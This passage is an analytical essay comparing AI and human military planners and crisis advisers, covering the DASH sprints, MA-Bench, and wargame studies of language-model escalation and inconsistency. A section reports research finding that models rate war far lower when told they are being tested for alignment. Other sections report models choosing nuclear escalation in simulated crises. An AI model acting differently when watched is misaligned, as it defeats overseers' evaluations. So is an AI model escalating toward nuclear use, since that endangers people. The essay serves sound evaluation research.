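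In comparisons like Meehl's, formulas often have their largest advantage over experts when every cue is weak, because people overlook faint patterns or apply them inconsistently. The formulas' forecasts are still often wrong, but less often than the experts'. Formulas fail when the meaning of a cue changes.

Software that warns of attacks shows how. Ogîgău-Neamțiu describes models that raise the estimated probability of an offensive when they detect more fuel deliveries, vehicle movements and massed troops. Suppose that, before any such signs, the chance of an offensive in a given month is 10%. In the past, a build-up came before 80% of offensives and also occurred in 20% of the months without one. Once a build-up appears, the probability is

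(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or about 31%.

The enemy then learns what the other side watches for and stages exercises, so a build-up occurs in 60% of the quiet months. The true probability falls to 0.08 ÷ 0.62, or about 13%, but the software continues to report 31% until someone corrects it. Its arithmetic is correct and consistent, but it repeats the same error each time. An experienced officer might suspect a trick sooner, or might be equally deceived.

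Kahneman and Klein set strict requirements for replacing a person with an algorithm. Its builders need a trustworthy list of the factors that matter, an outcome they can measure reliably, a body of similar cases, benefits that justify the cost, and conditions unlikely to change enough to make the algorithm obsolete. Supply forecasting can meet all of these for long periods. A model of an enemy general's intentions fails at least three, since he may fight only one campaign, his real aims may never come to light, and he will change his habits if he learns that someone is modelling them.

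Simulators can give a program the practice that war doesn't, but the skill it gains may not carry over to combat. In the 2020 AlphaDogfight contest, Heron Systems' program beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated air combat after learning from a vast number of practice fights. But Ogîgău-Neamțiu warns that a program can learn tactics that work only in the simulator, for example because they depend on perfect sensor information.

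### Prediction and judgement

Everything so far concerns prediction, in the broad sense of filling in missing information. Identifying a vehicle in a blurred image and estimating next week's fuel use are both predictions. In *Prediction and Judgment*, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2022) argue that a decision also requires data, judgement and action. By judgement, they mean deciding what matters and how much. They conclude that because AI makes prediction cheaper, it makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

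The launcher example from the beginning shows where the line falls. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged vehicle really is a launcher, *M* the harm from leaving a launcher alone, and *F* the harm from hitting the wrong vehicle. Leaving the law aside, a strike does less expected harm than holding fire only if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *M* ÷ *F* > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

With 18 launchers among 67 flags, this gives 2.7, as before. With 180 among 220, it gives about 0.2. Better software can improve *p* and so lower the threshold. But it can't determine how many drivers' deaths are as bad as one surviving launcher, because no data set contains the answer. Meehl's studies don't address that question either, since they scored forecasts, not value judgments.

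An earlier essay by the same two scholars sorts military work by how plentiful the data are and how hard the judgement is. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, reach these results:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

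People have the advantage in the last cell because machines do badly there, but people may do badly too. The two scholars write that judgement is hard, and harder when lives depend on it.

If someone must decide what to do with every machine prediction, as Goldfarb and Lindsay argue, then making predictions easier to produce creates more decisions, many of them for junior people near the fighting. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect these people to check whether the data behind a prediction are sound and to weigh the political effects of acting on it. An exhausted corporal might then no longer have to keep watch, but have to make these harder judgments instead.

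Commanders can reduce this burden when they can define in advance what should happen in which circumstances. They can make the judgement once, when rested and with a lawyer present, and apply it to many cases, as they already do with rules of engagement. This works only for situations that someone foresaw.

### Can a machine explain what the enemy is doing?

Hunter and Bowen (2023), international relations scholars at the University of Leicester, raise a more sweeping objection in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*. They argue that command depends on a type of reasoning that machine learning doesn't perform, and that more data or computing power won't change this.

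They say machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from past cases. If bridging equipment near a river has usually preceded a crossing, a model that detects such equipment will predict a crossing. War requires abduction, or inference to the best explanation, which starts from facts that don't fit and looks for an explanation. Suppose the enemy moves bridging equipment north while his ammunition goes south. An officer may guess that the northern move is a feint, an idea that could not come from counting past crossings. The officer may then work out what else should be true, such as field hospitals opening in the south, and send a drone to look.

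Kahneman and Klein give this view some support. They say a mark of real expertise is the ability to recognise when a situation fits no familiar pattern. They describe doctors who notice that a patient's case is unfamiliar and begin a deliberate search for the true diagnosis.

But even if only humans could reason abductively, that wouldn't make their conclusions reliable. The petty officer on the Vincennes, for example, may have settled on the first explanation that made sense to him. Many decisions before a strike also require little abduction, so the argument applies much more strongly to a general's plan than to an analyst's search for launchers. Its proponents nevertheless extend it to tactical command.

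The other reply is that the technology has changed. The journal received Hunter and Bowen's article on 3 November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, though they revised it until July 2023. In a note in the final version, they write that general AI exists only in science fiction. Given a few conflicting reports, today's language models can propose several explanations, state what one would expect to see if each were true, and suggest which further report would help to choose among them. This has the outward form of abduction, though whether the model truly reasons or imitates the reasoning in its training text is a philosophical question. A commander needs to know how often the top-ranked explanation is right, which can't be settled by arguing about types of logic.

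Language models also blur the boundary that Goldfarb and Lindsay drew. Older software needed precisely defined conditions, whereas a language model can apply a general instruction, such as to spare the town's water supply, to a case nobody specified. The commander still decides what matters, but can convey more of that judgment to the model in advance. The risk is that the model interprets the instruction differently from the commander and nobody notices in time.

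Language models still show serious weaknesses in trials run by armies. An article in Military Strategy Magazine reports that, in experiments at the US Army War College with staff officers from the Army's northern command, the models could not calculate dependably and lacked real geographical reasoning and reliable long-term memory. Engineers can fix some of this by connecting a model to a calculator or a mapping program, and such findings go out of date as new models appear. Still, a model's explanation of enemy movements is of little use if it misjudges how far the bridging equipment is from the river.

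Language models also lack the consistency that helped Meehl's formulas succeed, because they can give different answers to the same question. The 136 studies therefore provide little evidence about whether a chatbot would outperform an intelligence officer. A staff can recover some consistency by asking the model the same question many times and treating disagreement as a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the answers come from one model and may share a mistake.

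## How do AI planners compare with human staffs in tests?

The most direct comparisons of AI and human planners come from the US Air Force, which in 2025 began a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Most of the military participants were air battle managers, who follow a fight on screens and direct aircraft and other forces. The Air Force divides command into 52 choices, and each of the 2025 sprints dealt with one. Over two weeks, software companies and a team of military programmers wrote tools for that choice, and the Air Force compared the results with those of battle managers working unaided.

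The results are public only through press releases and officials' remarks to reporters. No published paper appears to explain how the Air Force scored the plans, how many it scored, or how each tool performed.

### Faster, with about as many errors

The first sprint, in April 2025, concerned the actions a commander could take on an object, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it, and which of them the rules and available time allowed. Four companies took part, along with the military programmers and battle managers from the United States and Canada. The battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then similar ones with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official release, reports that decisions with the software took a seventh of the time. It also reports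 that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as the unaided people and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

Because everyone worked without the software first, some of the gain may have come from practice. The Air Force could have separated the two effects by having half the crews start with the software. Still, practice is unlikely to make people seven times faster in two weeks, so the software probably produced much of the gain in speed.

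DASH-2, in July 2025, tested software for choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. This often means combining, for example, weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence and a data link between them. Six companies and the military programmers built tools that gave battle managers a ranked list of options, often with reasons. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software answered in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as people alone and matched their accuracy.

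Estimates of how much faster AI was than people in the Air Force's DASH wargames differ widely. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, a battle manager says the process takes about 10 minutes without AI, while Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, says the machines were sixteen times faster. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the same team, said people took about 16 minutes to produce three options and the software about 8 seconds to produce ten. From this, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was 400 times faster per option. The wait for a first set of options was 120 times shorter. None of these figures appears to include the time a person needs to check the software's options.

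General Claude also said that some of the software's plans would not work. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. A battle manager in a hurry could easily miss this mistake, because the weapon would have been a sensible choice on a clear day.

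His remarks don't contradict the official claim that the tools' accuracy was "on par" with people's, since the people made mistakes too. But the Air Force didn't publish the people's error rate. It said that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid and that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. If that tool was typical, "on par" would mean that people also got about three in ten wrong. The projected gain suggests that one repeated mistake caused most of the tool's errors. Engineers can fix such a mistake quickly once someone finds it.

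### The best machine and the average crew

In DASH-3, held in September 2025, the tools had to produce complete courses of action. Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that could approach its target by several routes, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance. Six companies and the military programmers again took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain.

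Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best machine's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the people's.

| Sprint | Task | Time taken | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Decide what can be done about an object | With software, a seventh of the unaided time | Software's errors on par with people's |
| DASH-2 | Choose weapons for a target | Software under 10 seconds, people 10 to 16 minutes | Accuracy on par; one tool about 70% valid |
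| DASH-3 | Draw up courses of action | Software under a minute, people about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |

The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% appears to describe the human participants as a whole. Picking the best tool after the test inflates its score, even if all the tools are equally good. Suppose that seven tools each had a true success rate of 80% and the Air Force scored 20 plans from each. The best would score about 91% on average. With the same number of plans, the best of seven human crews with a true rate of 48% would score about 63%. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but an air force that buys an average tool shouldn't expect 97%.

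Ohlund listed other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The people and the software had received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. Under pressure, the people often forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best tools retained everything. That advantage would carry over to any task whose facts fit in a briefing. However, the company with the winning tool had first reworked the spreadsheets and translated the written passages for its software. In war, someone would have to keep doing this work because the facts change by the hour.

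The human participants also faced unfamiliar problems. Alongside ordinary airstrikes, they had to investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Most had trained only for air operations, and one junior participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified substitutes for their real networks and data, which are classified. Unlike Klein's fire commanders, they had few familiar situations to recognise. The 48% may therefore be a poor guide to how battle managers plan the missions they know. It is more relevant to a large war, in which officers might well have to use satellites, ships and cyber units they have never trained with.

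Weather, which had caused the error in General Claude's example, played only a small part. The simulation couldn't fully include it, so staff announced events such as airfield closures and delays manually. A tool may never have been penalized for ignoring the effect of cloud on a sensor.

### Who decides that a plan is valid?

The Air Force scored the plans itself, and the team that ran DASH-3 wants to buy such software. The public accounts don't name the scorers, define "viable and tactically valid", or say whether the scorers knew which plans came from software. A scorer can identify some failures by calculation, such as an aircraft lacking the fuel to return, but whether a risk is acceptable or a plan serves the commander's intent is a matter of opinion.

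Military planners often disagree when grading plans. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), four planners with formal military education graded the same 190 narrow points in plans written by language models as pass or fail. They split two against two on 26 of the points. Their overall agreement was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If scoring in DASH-3 was similarly uncertain, another panel could have produced noticeably different percentages, although it probably would not have reversed the result.

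### Were the people under stress?

Ohlund said the organisers deliberately put the participants under stress. The participants had one hour, several kinds of problem and constant demands for an immediate plan. In DASH-2, he said, the scenario also kept operators "saturated with a realistic workload". These results are therefore more relevant to combat stress than a test of rested officers without time pressure would be.

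But the participants were in an office in downtown Las Vegas, not under fire, and nothing in the accounts suggests that the organisers deprived them of sleep or food. The Air Force also hasn't reported how the same people did on the same problems with plenty of time. Without that comparison, no one can tell how much of the 52% failure rate came from haste and how much from unfamiliar weapons, substitute data or a long briefing.

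There is also no public figure, for any of the three sprints, for how many of the plans that people chose with the software's help were valid. That figure matters most for AI-supported decisions. The first two sprints included runs in which people used the software, but the published accuracy figures describe the software's own answers. For DASH-3, the Air Force published one figure for the best machine and one for people. One DASH-3 participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a starting point, which suggests that people improved at least some of them.

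Ohlund said that none of the tools in DASH-3 was ready for planning staffs to use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. As an illustration, if each step succeeded 97% of the time and nobody corrected any errors, the whole chain would succeed about 67% of the time (0.97¹³). People at each step would catch some errors, but only if they had time to look.

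### The burden of checking

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of 6,000 solutions are valid, someone has to find the 1,800 that are wrong. The table extends this illustration to higher rates of validity and to a staff that looks only at the ten highest-ranked options for each of the 20 problems. It assumes that a flawed option is as likely to rank high as a valid one.

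| Share of options that are valid | Wrong among all 6,000 | Wrong among the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,800 | 60 |
| 90% | 600 | 20 |
| 97% | 180 | 6 |

Army leaders hope that units with Maven will make 1,000 decisions an hour. At that rate, a targeting cell would need six hours to check all 6,000 options, and the software could produce 36,000 more in that time. The cell could check the top 200 in 12 minutes. A staff would therefore look only at the top of the list, and the quality of the ranking would matter far more than the number of options. Many of the 300 options for each problem are probably slight variations of one another.

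Software can check some things, such as whether a missile has the range to reach its target. But the errors General Claude described arose because the programmers had left out a relevant factor, and an automatic check written by the same people may well leave it out too. An expert would then have to catch the remaining errors, and that expert may be the most tired person in the room.

Drafting more plans makes it less likely that all of them will fail, but the benefit is smaller when the plans share errors. If a staff drafts three plans and each independently has a 48% chance of being valid, all three will fail 14% of the time. For ten plans with a 70% chance each, that falls to about six in a million. Both figures assume that errors are independent, and software errors often aren't. If a tool ignores cloud, all ten of its plans may rely on infrared weapons on the same overcast day. Ten plans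 from one tool can therefore offer less protection than three from officers who think differently from one another.

### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force linked tools for all three tasks in an experiment called MASH, in which one company's output could become the next company's input. Space Force personnel joined the battle managers, and both groups judged the software's reasoning while its developers sat behind them. A captain says in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) that one assignment had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the software they completed five or six. His team had another week's practice by then, and the developers had improved the tools in response to comments.

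The release calls the options accurate but gives no rate of valid plans. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis was continuing, but that early trends again showed much faster decisions and more viable options. The rate of valid plans matters more now that the tools are linked, because a wrong judgement about what to do with an object affects the choice of weapon and then the plan.

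Another DASH followed in July. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes tools that recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. Henley's article of the same title reports that the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the simulation and set ambiguous problems without a perfect answer. Software measured each run, with and without the companies' tools, and showed the results to developers and operators at once. This is a more relevant comparison than the DASH-3 percentages, but the Air Force published no accuracy figures from it.

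### A simulated battle and a Chinese wargame

Playing a plan out in a simulator can avoid the problem of the scorer. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, did this at the US Army's research laboratory with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model. They gave the model excerpts from military doctrine, a description of the terrain, and a mission to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective. The model assigned an order to each of 16 friendly units, and a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II simulated the battle several times. Goecks and Waytowich compared the plans with those of a human expert and of programs that had learned by trial and error, and report that COA-GPT produced sound plans faster and adapted them more easily.

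The battle was much easier to plan than a real one because the model received the type and position of every enemy unit, and the enemy followed a script, defending fixed positions while its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. One expert is also too few to represent human planners. In some versions, people gave the software two rounds of standard feedback, first telling it to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's, then how to divide the ground forces. The scoring system added 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed or friendly unit across a bridge, and deducted 10 for each friendly unit lost or retreating over one. Losing a tank unit to destroy an infantry unit therefore left the score unchanged, though many commanders would refuse that trade.

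A Chinese test, *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), has a much broader human baseline. Yin and colleagues drew 1,208 questions from recorded games on a Chinese wargaming platform and put them to language models and about 150 people, ranging from beginners with some knowledge of game theory to national-level players and military instructors. They used different models in each of the test's three parts.

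| Part of the test | Best human group | Weakest human group | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the situation on the map | 79.9 (all people together) | Not reported | 58.2 |
| Reading the opponent | 85.7 | 77.9 | 49.1 |
| Making a plan | 92.3 | 45.0 | 60.0 |

The elite participants led by a wide margin in every part, and even the weakest group understood opponents far better than any model did. In making plans, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 60.0, which beat the average participants but trailed both the experts (80.7) and the elite. Whether AI plans better than people therefore depends on which people take the test. The operators in DASH-3 were working outside their specialities and may have been closer to the average participants than to the experts, which would help explain why the two results differ.

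Another language model scored the plans, partly for clarity and completeness. Language models write clearly even when they are wrong, so this scoring probably favoured the AI plans, which makes the experts' lead more convincing. But the AI planners tested date from early 2025, and newer models are much stronger, so the size of the gap is out of date.

### What current models leave out

MA-Bench, published in October 2026, covers newer models but has no human scores. It tests mission analysis, when a staff works out what its orders require, what it knows and what it must assume, before proposing a course of action. Twenty language models each received ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis, some incomplete or contradictory, and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Scale AI, then had another model check the briefs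 against 1,257 points written by planning experts.

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the points right. The pooled success rate for the main group of models was 58% on points that a single document stated outright, 49% on those that required combining several facts, and 33% on those that a planner had to infer. The models were weakest at working out what information the commander would need and which decisions lay ahead. Giving them more computing time to reason barely helped.

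About 60% of the failures were omissions. For example, one document named seven partner governments in a table. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited that table three times but wrote only "willing regional partners", which is of little use to someone who has to arrange landing rights. Such omissions are harder to catch than the unsuitable weapon in DASH-2, which an expert could find in the plan itself. Checking for omissions means going back to the documents, which takes much of the time the software was supposed to save.

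The briefs also contained three to five of the mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs in mid-sentence, including all of its briefs on one of the ten crises. Readers would notice this failure more easily than the mistakes.

The 62% is the share of expected points included in a brief, while DASH-3's 97% is the share of plans that were acceptable. DASH-3's task would also favour the software, because its best tool worked from cleaned tables of weapons and probabilities, whereas the models in MA-Bench had to identify the relevant information in a large amount of prose.

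A human staff might score above or below 62%. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not produce human-written briefs for comparison because each one takes a planning team a week or more. Given that week, a staff would probably notice the seven governments. If it had only one night, it would have to leave things out, as the models did, and no one has yet measured whether it would leave out more.

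## Do language models handle crises as experienced officers do?

The planners in the Air Force trials already had permission to fight. In a crisis, leaders must first decide whether to use force and how far to go. Real crises are too rare and dangerous for experiments, so researchers use wargames, in which players respond to an invented crisis. Since 2024, several teams have run wargames with language models as the players.

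### Experts and models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared language models with experienced people. Their 214 participants came from the armed forces, intelligence, government and universities, and worked in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a simulated stand-off near Taiwan between a US aircraft carrier group and a swarm of small Chinese militia boats. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

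The game had two moves. In the first, a team recommended a response and decided how freely the ships could use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the team learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and recommended what to do next. The moves offered 21 possible actions in total, and the designers made sure none was clearly best.

Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, played the same game. For each team, a model wrote an imaginary discussion among six advisers and then stated their choices. For 16 of the 21 actions, a statistical test found no clear difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With 48 human teams, such a test can miss real differences.

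The models were more aggressive than the experts in some respects but not others. In the first move, all three were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon help with targeting, and GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to recommend firing at the Chinese boats. GPT-3.5 recommended this more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. Protecting American lives came first on the list and may have had more influence on its recommendations.

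GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions but was also the most likely of the three models to open fire. Counting matches gives every action equal weight, but an adviser who agrees with the experts on sanctions but not on opening fire could still start a war.

Lamparth and colleagues also checked how often teams acted aggressively in the second move, depending on what they had done in the first.

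| Players | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

Experts who started cautiously were the most likely to remain cautious after the misfire. But the margins of error are wide. The experts' 65% could be anywhere from 50% to 78%, so GPT-4 may not have differed from them.

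The advisers the models imagined hardly ever disagreed with each other, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Telling a model that all its advisers were strict pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no statistically significant difference to its choices. A commander could not have got a real second opinion by asking one of these models to argue as a dissenting adviser.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 in games with no human players. In each game, one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter (2025) report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that all five escalated at first, and that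 the jumps in escalation followed no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones and that nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one of the five not trained on human ratings of its answers, which suggests that such training reduces escalation.

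Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because armies would no longer choose any of these models. Later researchers applied the methods established in these studies to newer models.

### Asking the same question twenty times

Consistency is easier to study than accuracy because researchers can measure it without knowing the right answer. They give the model the same crisis repeatedly, then reword it, and measure how much the advice changes. They can count identical answers when the model picks from a list, but when it writes freely they need a way to tell a change of advice from a change of wording.

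Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, used a slightly modified version of the Taiwan game. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) for written advice to the president, 20 times each, and compared every answer with every other, which makes 190 pairs. A separate program represented each word as a list of numbers that depended on the words around it. It then matched each word to the most similar one in the other answer and combined the matches into a similarity score. The measure is

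inconsistency = average of (1 − similarity) over all 190 pairs.

Identical answers score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. To interpret the values in between, Shrivastava and colleagues altered ordinary texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms produced a score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping most of the wording 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign that the content differed.

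All five models gave answers that differed in content, and GPT-4 was the least consistent. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, the first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops. The other advised spending $200 million to speed up delivery of automated defences and letting crews drive off militia boats with flares and sound cannon. Both also proposed going to the United Nations. A sensible president might follow either answer, so the score doesn't show that either was bad advice.

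Part of the variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. Lowering it made the OpenAI models' answers more consistent, but they still differed in content at 0.2 (the default is 1.0). Shrivastava and colleagues then set the temperature to zero and reworded the question without changing its meaning. For most models, this varied the advice about as much as a temperature of 0.2 had. Two staff officers will seldom word a question identically, so a low temperature alone can't guarantee that they get the same advice.

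The models were more consistent when asked about the misfire than about the crisis as a whole, probably because there were fewer sensible ways to respond to the misfire. A staff may therefore get more consistent advice by asking narrower questions.

### Newer models in nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports on 21 simulated crises between two nuclear-armed rivals, played by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced its own, and then chose an action that could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one and told only that model.

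Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear strikes on the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. Payne's figures for each model are the share of its games in which it reached a given level or higher.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
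|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The much-repeated 95% is the share of games in which at least one side reached the tactical nuclear level or higher on Payne's scale. Counting each side separately gives 32 of 42, or 76%. Some of these 32 may only have threatened strategic strikes, because the scale ranks that threat above tactical use. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice but never chose it. Both times the accident rule escalated its choice, which was a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose all-out war once.

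Eight of the options were concessions of some kind, but no model chose any of them in 329 turns, however badly it was losing. When the models de-escalated, they only reduced the violence.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This weakens the argument that, because software feels no time pressure, its advice will stay steady when time is short. But a deadline also changes the incentives, since a player facing permanent defeat on the last turn has little to lose from a desperate gamble. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from the effect of the scenarios' stories.

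League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result. Their AI players controlled two nuclear powers with an old border dispute, wrote their own moves and set their own aims. The players avoided war, and did so again after the designers gave one side more tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives, rather than a tendency in the models, may cause escalation. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in its aims and its free-form moves, so they can't say which difference mattered.

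If they are right, a commander's orders could affect a model's advice more than the choice of model does. Military orders nearly always state an objective, so Payne's games may be closer to military use than games in which players set their own aims.

### Eight models, five answers each

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models single questions instead of running long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate. In those 76, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order.

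| Model | Same answer all five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to one question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Requiring five identical answers is a strict test, since a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would pass on only about 44% of questions (0.85⁵). The last column is more worrying because the answers differ so widely. On 11% of questions, a model recommended no escalation in one run and a nuclear option in another.

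The models chose a nuclear option in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Consistency didn't imply restraint, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often.

Both studies included GPT-5.2, which recommended nuclear use far less often here than in Payne's games. Repetition explains part of the gap, because Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance per turn gives about a 28% chance of it happening at least once in 16 turns. The rest may come from the opponent's provocations, the deadlines or the need to win. A model that looks restrained when it answers one question may therefore behave very differently over a long crisis.

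The advice also depended on which state received it. Across all models, the share of nuclear options was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use, and a quarter of the answers they examined for China cited its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike raised the share by up to 8 percentage points, but the increase was significant for only three models.

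The language a model reasons in can also affect its recommendations. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

A fixed list of options may also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Those answers usually combined options or attached conditions, as a human adviser might.

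### A sentence about testing

All these studies assume that models behave the same way in tests as in service. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, gives a reason to doubt this. He asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to launch a full-scale war from 0 to 100. He set five factors to either low or high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times. He then repeated the experiment with one added sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values.

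With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3. It fell for all 20 models, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview it fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The probability of success had the largest effect on the rating for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 with it. This was mostly because success and public support counted for less; the relative weight of civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

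If an army's prompt says that the model is being tested for safety, the model may therefore give more peaceful advice in the test than it later gives officers. Chupilkin's experiment doesn't prove that any model deliberately deceives its testers, because the sentence announcing the test may have worked as an instruction to consider human values. The questions were also very abstract and had no operational details.

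Unusually, though, they come close to having a right answer. The stated aim of the war was to force another government to change its policy, and international law doesn't permit war for that purpose. An adviser who followed the law should have rated all 32 wars near zero, however likely they were to succeed.

### Reducing escalation with simple instructions

If one sentence can change a model's advice this much, users can exploit that sensitivity. Elbaum and Panter used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to rerun the peaceful opening scenario from Rivera and colleagues' game. They ran each version ten times and scored the countries' actions from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

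| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh objectives against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The de-escalation instruction eliminated nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature because officers without technical training can apply such changes at no cost.

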